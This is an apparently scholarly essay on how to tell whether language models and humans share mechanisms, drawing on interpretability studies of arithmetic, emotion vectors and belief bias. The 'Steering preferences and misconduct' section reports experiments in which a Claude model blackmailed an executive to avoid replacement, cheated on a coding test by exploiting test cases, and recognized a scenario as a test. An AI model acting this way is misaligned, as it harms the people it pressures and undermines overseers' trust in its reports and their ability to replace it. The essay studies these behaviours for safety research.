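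A model can also have a general method for a task before that method controls its output. Networks that learn modular addition often begin by memorizing the training examples. Nanda and colleagues found that a general method then forms alongside the memorized answers, but accuracy on new sums becomes nearly perfect only as training removes those answers. A behavioral test before then would suggest that the network had no general method.

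Merullo and colleagues found evidence of such a mix in language models by removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite text and to answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on general principles or on many shortcuts. This is true of average scores, since a model that gets 95 percent of a test right might use a general method throughout, or only on the items where its shortcuts fail. But the conclusion is too strong for behavioral evidence in general, because a tester can choose inputs on which a particular shortcut would give the wrong answer.

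People use shortcuts too, so finding them in a model doesn't by itself show that the model differs from people. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether two systems share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes, as with Marr's child and cash register. Philosophers call this the problem of grain. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In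 the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct sum is the candidate that best fits all the groups.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections. Two programmers can implement it with different data structures and produce very different machine code, but both programs carry out breadth-first search. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm in McCracken and colleagues' description and two in the formulas above, and both descriptions can be correct.

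Some researchers specify the level of detail in their definition of a shared mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), two networks share an interpretation if the same explicit program correctly summarizes the causes and effects inside both. Two-layer and six-layer networks can meet this standard.

The same problem arises when we compare models with people. Both Claude and a person adding 36 and 59 on paper work out the last digit separately, so they share a mechanism at that level of description. But the person then carries a 1 and adds the tens, while Claude estimates the size of the whole sum at the same time as it works out the last digit.

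Whether two systems share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description of the mechanism includes. If a mechanism is just whatever turns certain inputs into certain outputs, every behavioral match guarantees a shared mechanism, and claiming one adds nothing to the observation that the behavior matches. Hardly any two networks share a mechanism if the description includes every weight. A useful description includes the details that make a difference to the question. In the trading case, these include whether GPT-4 represents what its manager believes, but probably not how many attention heads carry the information.

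### Competence without human steps

A model that works differently from people may still be good at a task. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks genuine competence if it solves a task by a different strategy from ours. Suppose a model learns a general algorithm for addition that no person uses. It can still add, and might do so better than people. A model that had only memorized a long list of sums would not be competent in the same sense, because it couldn't handle sums missing from the list. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible the model's method is.

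Even if evidence shows that a model doesn't conceal information by human-like steps, it might still do so reliably by a method no person would use. This matters for safety because people who look only for the human method might miss it.

### Whether behavior is evidence at all

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues against a general rule that behavior is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. One such reason might be that a system's words are connected to the things they refer to. We might adopt this rule if many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, but Rushing considers it incoherent. Rushing attributes it to several critics of language models, including Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus, who worry that people see minds everywhere.

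Let H be the hypothesis that a system understands language. Rushing's version of the rule makes four claims:

1. Considered alone, passing a test doesn't change the probability of H.
2. If the system has the relevant feature, passing raises the probability of H.
3. If the system lacks the feature, failing lowers the probability of H.
4. Among systems that pass, H is more probable for those with the feature.

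Together these claims imply that a system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes. For example, a trash can would be more likely to have words connected to the world because it doesn't answer our questions.

Some invented probabilities of H show why:

| | System passes | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Without the feature | 0.3 | 0.1 |

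In both rows, passing makes understanding more probable. But the first claim requires the overall probability of H to be the same whether the system passes or fails. If that probability is 0.5, one third of the systems that pass must have the feature (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5), compared with two thirds of the systems that fail (2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.5).

This refutes the general rule, but a particular test can still be uninformative if training on human text makes the answer equally likely with or without understanding. A critic who makes this objection cannot also say that the answer would be evidence both in systems with the feature and in systems without it, unless giving the answer counts against having the feature.

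Rushing also rejects the milder rule that behavior is very weak evidence, arguing that anyone who follows it must usually either accept a similar absurdity or believe that the system was almost certain to pass anyway. This argument is less convincing. Suppose a critic thinks the feature is rare, with a probability of 2 percent if a system passes and 1 percent if it fails. If the system has the feature, the probability that it understands is 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure. If it lacks the feature, those probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001.

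The probability of understanding is then about 2 percent for a system that passes and 0.2 percent for one that fails. This critic agrees that passing is evidence of understanding, but can still reasonably doubt that a system that passes understands language, even if few systems pass. And for a model trained on human text, it isn't absurd to think that human-like answers were almost certain whether or not the model understands language.

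Rushing recommends estimating how likely a behavior would be under each plausible explanation of it, and revising those explanations when a system does something unexpected. This is good advice even if one rejects the argument against the milder rule.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Safety testers often want to know what a model will do after release. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well past behavior can predict this. They assume that an agent has a world model and chooses the action it predicts will have the best results on average. They also assume that, in the setting where the past behavior occurred, the agent is right about the effects of its actions and observers know those effects too.

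One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different models of the world fit the data on earlier patients perfectly but disagree about the new ones. Their equations give these success rates:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
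| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 with the first model and treatment 0 with the second. More data on the earlier patients wouldn't show which model is correct, because both predict exactly the same data.

Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out an action. In this simple case, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 only if

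P(condition and success | treatment 1) + P(condition and failure | treatment 0) > 1

where the condition is having the blood pressure that the drug will produce. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. Neither probability can be larger than the share of earlier patients who had the condition. So if the treatments don't affect blood pressure, more than half of those patients must have had it before the observer can rule out anything.

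Observing the agent in several settings narrows down what it might do in a new one. But if the agent learns that its situation has changed without learning how, its past behavior can't rule out any action. These limits hold even with unlimited data and an agent that always chooses rationally given its own beliefs and goals. Evaluators can avoid them by testing the agent in the new setting or learning more about its model of the world.

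### Tests that separate rival mechanisms

Success on a familiar task seldom helps to decide between two mechanisms, because training favors any mechanism that succeeds there.

Errors are often more informative than average accuracy. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories but almost the same average accuracy, 98.6 and 98.5 percent. The networks in each pair gave different answers to 2.7 percent of the items. Since each was wrong on only about 1.5 percent, they must have made most of their mistakes on different items.

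Different mistakes don't prove that two networks use different algorithms, because the same algorithm can have different weak spots after different training. A pattern of errors that we would expect specifically from one mechanism is better evidence. For example, suppose a network doing modular addition makes most of its mistakes on pairs of numbers that lie on opposite sides when the numbers are arranged in a circle. This makes it much more likely that the network uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions to find their sum. A tester who can see the network's output scores may find the same pattern there even if the network makes no mistakes.

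Altering a task can expose a shortcut, but it can also add a new difficulty. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed people on letter puzzles, such as working out how MNO should change if ABC changes to ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

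Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did poorly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this difficulty with counting could explain the drop in performance. A tester could check by giving the models the counting problem alone, or by numbering the letters for them.

A fair comparison between people and models also requires giving both similar instructions and practice. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

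Testing a model on new inputs is most useful for ruling out memorization. Li and colleagues left all Othello games with one opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data. The trained network still chose legal moves in those games, so it couldn't have been recalling them from training. But success on new inputs doesn't distinguish between two general methods. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both work on sums that a network has never seen. To tell them apart, a tester has to know both well enough to find pairs of numbers on which their scores would differ.

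## What evidence from inside a model can decide

A researcher who can look inside a network can read its activity, change it and observe the effects, so they don't have to find inputs on which rival mechanisms would give different answers. The table lists five kinds of finding, ordered so that each counts against a possibility that the findings above it leave open.

| Finding | What it counts against | What a sceptic can still say |
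|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from the activity | The model has no information about the property | The model doesn't use the information |
| Steering or patching changes behavior as predicted | The information can't affect behavior | The change works by a route the model doesn't normally take |
| The effect occurs at the place and time the hypothesis names | The change is a general disturbance | Several mechanisms could use the information at that point |
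| An algorithm's steps map onto the network, and the match survives interventions | Algorithms that predict other results | The map does the computing, or another algorithm fits as well |
| The finding holds on new inputs | The match depends on the examples used to find it | People may not use that algorithm |

A study of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides examples of four of the five steps. It doesn't map an explicit algorithm onto the network, so that step needs a different example.

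### Reading emotions from Claude's activity

Claude sometimes writes as if it were pleased, worried or frustrated. To find out why, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, with instructions never to name it. They then recorded the model's activity on the stories and calculated a direction for each emotion:

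vector for an emotion = average activity on its stories − average activity across all emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The messages differed by only one digit, but in the model's later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams, which is a dangerous dose.

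The emotion vectors differ mainly along a dimension that correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (correlation 0.81), and another dimension correlates with ratings of intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising because a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show the same structure. A model trained on human text could learn how emotions relate to one another whatever mechanism it uses.

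A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on the activity of a language model with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success. Random weights still turn different words into different activity, so a probe can learn which activity goes with praise. The paper's title refers to a similar result from brain imaging. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately hadn't corrected for the large number of comparisons.

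Researchers can guard against false discoveries by applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and counting only the part of the result that the random copy doesn't reproduce. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features while reproducing 71 percent of the variation in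 the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with interpretability scores when the language model's own weights are random.

The emotion vectors come from averages over labeled stories rather than from an autoencoder, so these results don't count directly against them. But the comparison with a random network is relevant to any claim based only on reading the vectors.

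### Steering preferences and misconduct

To test whether the vectors affect behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

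They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the original correlations were good predictors of the effects of steering (correlation 0.85).

They also steered Claude in two tests of misconduct. In the first, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In the second, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest method allows, but it can pass by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The steering changed the model's activity by about a twentieth of its usual size:

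| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Steering in opposite directions along the same vector had opposite effects, whereas mere disruption would probably have had similar effects in both directions. Steering toward "sad" made blackmail less common, as did steering toward "happy", so not every unpleasant emotion leads to blackmail. As steering toward "angry" grew stronger, blackmail became more common and then less common, because at higher strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

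In the coding test, a model steered toward desperation could cheat without showing obvious emotion in its text. A reader of the transcript would have had no reason to suspect that a representation of desperation had contributed to the cheating.

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Steering also adds activity that the model might not produce by itself, so these results show what the vectors can do but not how much they contribute to Claude's ordinary behavior.

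### Whether the vector is active at the right time

If desperation normally contributes to cheating, the vector should become active before the model decides to cheat. In one unsteered run of the coding test, the vector's activity was fairly low at first, rose as the model's attempts failed, was high when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared six versions of the blackmail scenario, running each fifty times. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model had written anything. This is evidence that the vector affects the model's behavior even when researchers aren't steering with it, but six versions is a small sample, and they might differ in other ways that affect blackmail.

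The timing also counts against the hypothesis that these vectors record a lasting mood like a person's. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, a user or a fictional character. The model may still use its attention heads to retrieve earlier emotions when they become relevant.

Even perfect timing would leave at least two explanations. The model might be in a state that works like human desperation, or it might be working out what a desperate character would do and writing that. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. They argue that the representations still matter, because the model acts in the world through that character. That is a good reason for safety researchers to monitor the vectors, but it doesn't show that the steps from desperation to blackmail are the ones a person would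 take.

### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

To compare those steps, researchers need to write them down as an algorithm and look for that algorithm in the network. Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether they have found it. It requires the algorithm to predict what the network will do when researchers change the part that supposedly corresponds to one of the algorithm's steps.

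Take the school method for adding two-digit numbers. It carries a 1 when adding 27 and 64, which gives 91, but carries nothing when adding 18 and 11. If someone worked out the first sum but used the carry from the second, the answer would be 81. Researchers can make the same swap in a network. They copy the activity that supposedly represents the carry from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64, then check whether it answers 81. They repeat this with many pairs of sums and calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy:

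accuracy = swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

This is more demanding than showing that a patch changes the answer, because the algorithm predicts the new answer in every case.

A network rarely stores a quantity like the carry in a single unit, so researchers train a map that converts the network's activity into another set of numbers, one or more of which are supposed to represent the carry. They swap those numbers and convert the result back into activity.

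A sufficiently flexible map makes the test too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that each input produces different activity and that each answer can be produced by some pattern of activity. The map can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself, by using the activity to identify the inputs and arranging the result so that the network gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

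The researchers also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With these maps, the algorithm seemed to fit the random models perfectly, even though the models couldn't do the task. Testing a random network exposes this misleading fit, and so does testing the maps on names that the researchers didn't use to train them, because accuracy on those names was low.

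Researchers can also allow only linear maps, which combine the network's values by weighted sums. In the same experiments, the fit of linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction assumes that networks represent the relevant quantities linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that represent sequences of symbols nonlinearly, though it states that no pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable that way.

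Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for the carry in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that gets about 99 percent of two-digit sums right. Simple rotations of the model's activity hadn't revealed a carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to. Swapping the supposed carry between sums often changed the answer by ten, as it would if the model used the school method.

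The map had joined two unrelated directions. One distinguished sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions from the model's activity, the model still got 98.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at about 99.1 percent. The model probably wasn't using the supposed carry, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

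The same kind of map made another model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, a rule no competent model of English follows. For real agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the examples already lay in the regions that produced the right verb. Checking whether examples already lie in the right regions is a second way to expose a false match.

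Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that steering could mislead in a similar way. One part of the "desperate" vector might respond to desperate situations while an unrelated part makes blackmail more likely. Seeing less blackmail after steering away from the vector wouldn't rule this out, because the steering would push against both parts. Researchers would have to check whether the part that responds to desperate situations also makes blackmail more likely.

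### Many explanations of one network

Even when an algorithm passes the test legitimately, other algorithms can pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could search it almost exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections that could do the task alone. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They could interpret each one as a series of logical steps in 536 ways on average, which gave about 45,500 interpretations in total. They then started from two algorithms and looked for where the network might be running them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

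As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This fits the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but it is also a reason to expect many explanations when a task is simple.

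These were toy networks, and nobody can count all the explanations of a large language model's behavior. Many of the differences between explanations may be irrelevant to whether the model works as people do. For example, Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If every explanation that passes the tests includes the step in dispute, such as GPT-4 representing what its manager believes, researchers don't have to choose among them. If only some include it, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

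### New inputs of a different kind

Sofroniew and colleagues found their vectors using stories, but the vectors also responded to the expected emotions in ordinary documents, users' requests and transcripts of safety tests. Vectors built from dialogues gave similar results. The vectors are therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of the original stories.

Another of their probes failed this test. They had trained it to detect what a character was feeling even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues,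 and didn't claim to have found a lasting emotional state.

The supposed carry in Llama worked even on sums the researchers hadn't used to find it, because the two directions the map had joined were present for those sums too. New inputs therefore need to differ from the old ones in whatever way could explain a false match.

### How much one finding adds

In the earlier example, the probability that a model trained on human text shared a mechanism with people was 0.22 after it had behaved like them. Suppose researchers then look inside the model and find a step that a theory of human thinking predicts. The probability of this finding is 0.7 if the mechanism is shared and 0.1 if it isn't, so the Bayes factor is 7:

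odds = (0.22 / 0.78) × 7 ≈ 1.97

The probability rises to about 0.66. Finding a human-like step can be stronger evidence than the behavior, which had a Bayes factor of only 1.125, because training doesn't directly reward such steps.

This depends on how easily the method would produce the same finding if the mechanism were different, which is what the controls test:

| Probability of the finding under a different mechanism | Bayes factor | Probability of a shared mechanism |
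|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.66 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.22 |

The first row might apply to a finding that appears only in the trained network, holds on different kinds of input and disappears when researchers remove the relevant activity. The last row applies if the method would find the step just as often in a random network.

The Bayes factor also depends on the hypothesis. The emotion vectors are strong evidence that representations of emotion concepts can influence Claude's behavior, but much weaker evidence that Claude has the mechanism behind human emotion, because a model that only predicts what emotional characters will do would also need to represent emotions.

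### Whether internal findings need behavior

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers rely too heavily on internal findings when they attribute beliefs, desires or intentions to a model. Researchers typically list what a belief does, such as tracking the truth and guiding action, and then look for something inside the model that does the same. Friedman and Duede object that states other than beliefs could also fit the list.

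Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. A defense lawyer might accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says in court, much as a belief would. But it depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across settings. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes.

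Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start with behavior in many contexts, varying the prompts, the tools a model can use, the earlier conversation, and the model's instructions or training. They borrow an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied this sense by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunt, they realized that signals reaching the whole body come mainly from other fish, while prey affect only a small part of the field. They then applied signals to a smaller area and found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

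The emotion study supports part of this case. A researcher who tested only the released version of Claude in the blackmail scenario might conclude that desperation doesn't lead it to blackmail, when the model had recognized that it was being tested. The probe for hidden emotions also looked successful until the researchers tried it on a wider range of text.

But the example of belief and acceptance supports testing in more contexts, not preferring behavior to internal evidence. Researchers can vary the stakes and also record what happens inside the model. They may need to do both, because a model trained on human text could write like someone who believes a claim or like someone who merely accepts it, whatever state it is in. When Claude cheated without showing emotion, nothing in its behavior revealed a cause that the researchers had introduced themselves.

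In the fish research, too, scientists learned which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt, but to find the filter they also had to study how the fish processed those signals. Researchers can use behavior to decide what to look for and where a finding should hold, and internal evidence to choose between mechanisms that produce the same behavior.

Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can be useful, but say they aren't even the largest part of understanding models. That may be right for the practical questions they start from, such as when to trust a model or how to predict what it will do. It is less plausible for the question of whether a model and a person reach the same answer by the same steps.

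### Evidence about people

Comparing a model's mechanism with a human's requires an account of both, so even a complete account of the model's would not be enough. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning behavior modeled on that of people experiencing emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They don't conclude that Claude feels anything, and they warn that its mechanisms may be quite different from those in the human brain.

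In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. In people, they argue, an emotion does more than influence what a person says or chooses. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and affects what the person remembers. These changes last for a while and then fade. They see no comparable reorganization in Claude, whose network has the same structure each time it produces a token.

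Although the model's structure is fixed, how much each attention head draws on each part of the text depends on the input. Researchers could steer Claude toward fear and measure whether its attention heads concentrate on the threatening parts. Processing speed is harder to compare, since the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, but researchers could count how many tokens of reasoning it writes before deciding. In each case, evidence about people provides a specific prediction to test.

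Goldenberg and Gross also cite an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies, in which Lindquist and colleagues found no brain regions that were consistently and specifically active for particular emotions. Goldenberg and Gross take Claude's consistent vectors as a sign that it represents the meaning of emotion words rather than having emotions. But averaging over 1,200 stories would give one vector for each emotion no matter how much the individual stories differed. A fair comparison would measure how much activity varies from one case of fear to another in both people and the model, at a similar level of detail.

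Psychologists studying addition could start with response times. If people carry, 27 + 64 should take them longer than a sum of similar size that needs no carry. Brain recordings might show when information about the carry appears but, like a probe, they wouldn't show that the brain uses it. Brain injuries can provide evidence about use. If an injury left someone able to add single digits but unable to carry, the two abilities would seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. Injuries are less precise than deleting a direction from a network, because they often damage several things at once.

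Evidence from inside a model is weaker when the human mechanism is uncertain. Suppose psychologists think people are equally likely to use the step found in the model or some other step. If people use another step, researchers would find this one in a model that shares the human mechanism only by mistake, with probability 0.1. If the mechanism is shared, the probability of the finding is then the average of 0.7 and 0.1, or 0.4. The Bayes factor falls from 7 to 4, and the probability of a shared mechanism rises from 0.22 to only about 0.53.

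## Human-like reasoning and its errors

Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence than shared successes that people and language models use a common method. A teacher is more likely to suspect a common source when two students make the same odd mistake than when they give the same correct answers. The students may have learned the same faulty method, or one may have copied from the other. Both are also possible for language models, because the people who make the mistakes wrote most of the training text.

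### Believable conclusions

The best-studied shared mistake is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by whether it follows. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, give this example:

*All students read. Some readers are professors. Therefore, some students are professors.*

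The argument "all students are readers, some readers are professors, therefore some students are professors" is invalid, because the readers who are professors might not include any students. Its conclusion may well be true, so the flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form with a false conclusion: all dogs are animals, some animals are cats, therefore some dogs are cats. People tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports a similar bias in language models.

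Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the bias with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They built them from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it judged this share of the arguments correctly:

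| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

They summarize the bias as a single number, the content effect:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

The content effect is 0 if belief makes no difference to accuracy and 1 if belief settles every answer. It was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for a newer model, Qwen3-14B, which also made a different mix of mistakes. Qwen3-14B accepted only 61 percent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but rejected 91 percent of the invalid arguments with believable ones. Its bias consisted mostly of rejecting valid arguments, whereas the usual example of belief bias is accepting an invalid one. Two systems can have the same content effect and err in opposite ways, so a comparison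 with people should measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

### A circuit that suppresses the repeated term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that complete valid syllogisms. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small early OpenAI model, on texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C. An easy mistake is B, which would repeat the first premise.

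Kim and colleagues patched activity between runs and found that some attention heads push the model toward repeating the first premise. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises. A head in a middle layer then lowers the score of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction. Replacing these heads' activity with its average made the model worse at the task. When the researchers did this to all the other heads instead, the model performed as well as before.

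They then replaced the letters with words. In arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the same heads were still enough to restore the model's performance. In arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", these heads were still necessary but no longer enough.

Another test changed only the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. On average, this made almost no difference to the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but weakened it considerably when they were words. The size of that drop varied widely between arguments. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit.

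The circuit does little logical reasoning, so "logic overridden by belief" is a poor description of this. Kim and colleagues call it an error-correction mechanism and contrast it with the way human experts apply abstract rules. GPT-2 Medium chose the right term in 67 percent of arguments of this form, but in only 4 percent of arguments of the hardest of the 15 valid forms they tried. Suppressing a repeated term can also give the right answer without applying a logical rule. After "All A are B. All C are B", nothing follows about how A and C are related, but a system that merely avoided B might still continue with C. The study used only valid arguments, so it can't show how a model comes to accept an invalid one.

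### Overlapping directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the judgment itself. They recorded larger models' activity just before each answer and calculated a direction for validity:

validity direction = average activity before "valid" − average activity before "invalid"

They calculated a second direction in the same way from a task in which the models judged whether single statements were true or false. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the two models they studied most closely, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction had little in common with directions from two other yes-or-no tasks, one about harmful requests and one about categories (similarities between −0.17 and 0.13).

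The overlap affected the models' verdicts. Steering with the truth direction in some later layers changed many verdicts about validity, and steering with the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. Across ten models and several wordings of the task, more overlap tended to go with a larger content effect. Steering Qwen2.5-32B away from the activity typical of judging truth cut its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy at about 82 percent.

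Alternatively, both directions may partly reflect a tendency to approve, since "valid" and "true" are both favorable answers. The comparison with "harmless", another favorable answer, counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Asking the models to answer with arbitrary letters would test it more directly. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Heit, for example, has argued that belief bias is a response bias, meaning that believable conclusions make people more inclined to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

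Valentino and colleagues also probed and steered models from several families on about 16,000 syllogisms. They could most easily read information about validity and plausibility from layers roughly three quarters of the way through the models. Steering there reduced the content effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 31 percentage points to 14 and raised its accuracy from 78 to 85 percent. But simple steering didn't improve two of the eight models they tested without worked examples. These results show that changing a model's internal activity can reduce the content effect, but they don't identify the steps that produce it.

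### Which theory of the human error?

To say that models make the mistake the way people do, we need to know how people make it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) describes a long-standing disagreement. Some psychologists think ordinary reasoning doesn't separate an argument's form from its content, at least without slow, deliberate thought or training. Others think people do reason with formal logic, but make mistakes because their attention or memory is limited, or because they interpret the words of the problem as they would in conversation.

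The evidence from models is also mixed. GPT-2's circuit looks more like a formal ability that other heads disrupt. The overlapping directions in the Qwen models look more like a failure to separate form from content. Both interpretations could be right, since the studies used different models and tasks, but a researcher could then find support in language models for either theory of human reasoning.

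Dual-process theory, the most influential account of belief bias in people, distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let Qwen3-14B write out its reasoning before answering, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014, roughly what we would expect if slow thinking corrected a fast intuition. Inside the models, however, validity and truth overlapped about as much as before, and steering with the truth direction could still change a verdict on validity. So the written reasoning probably helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the model work out the answer before giving its verdict.

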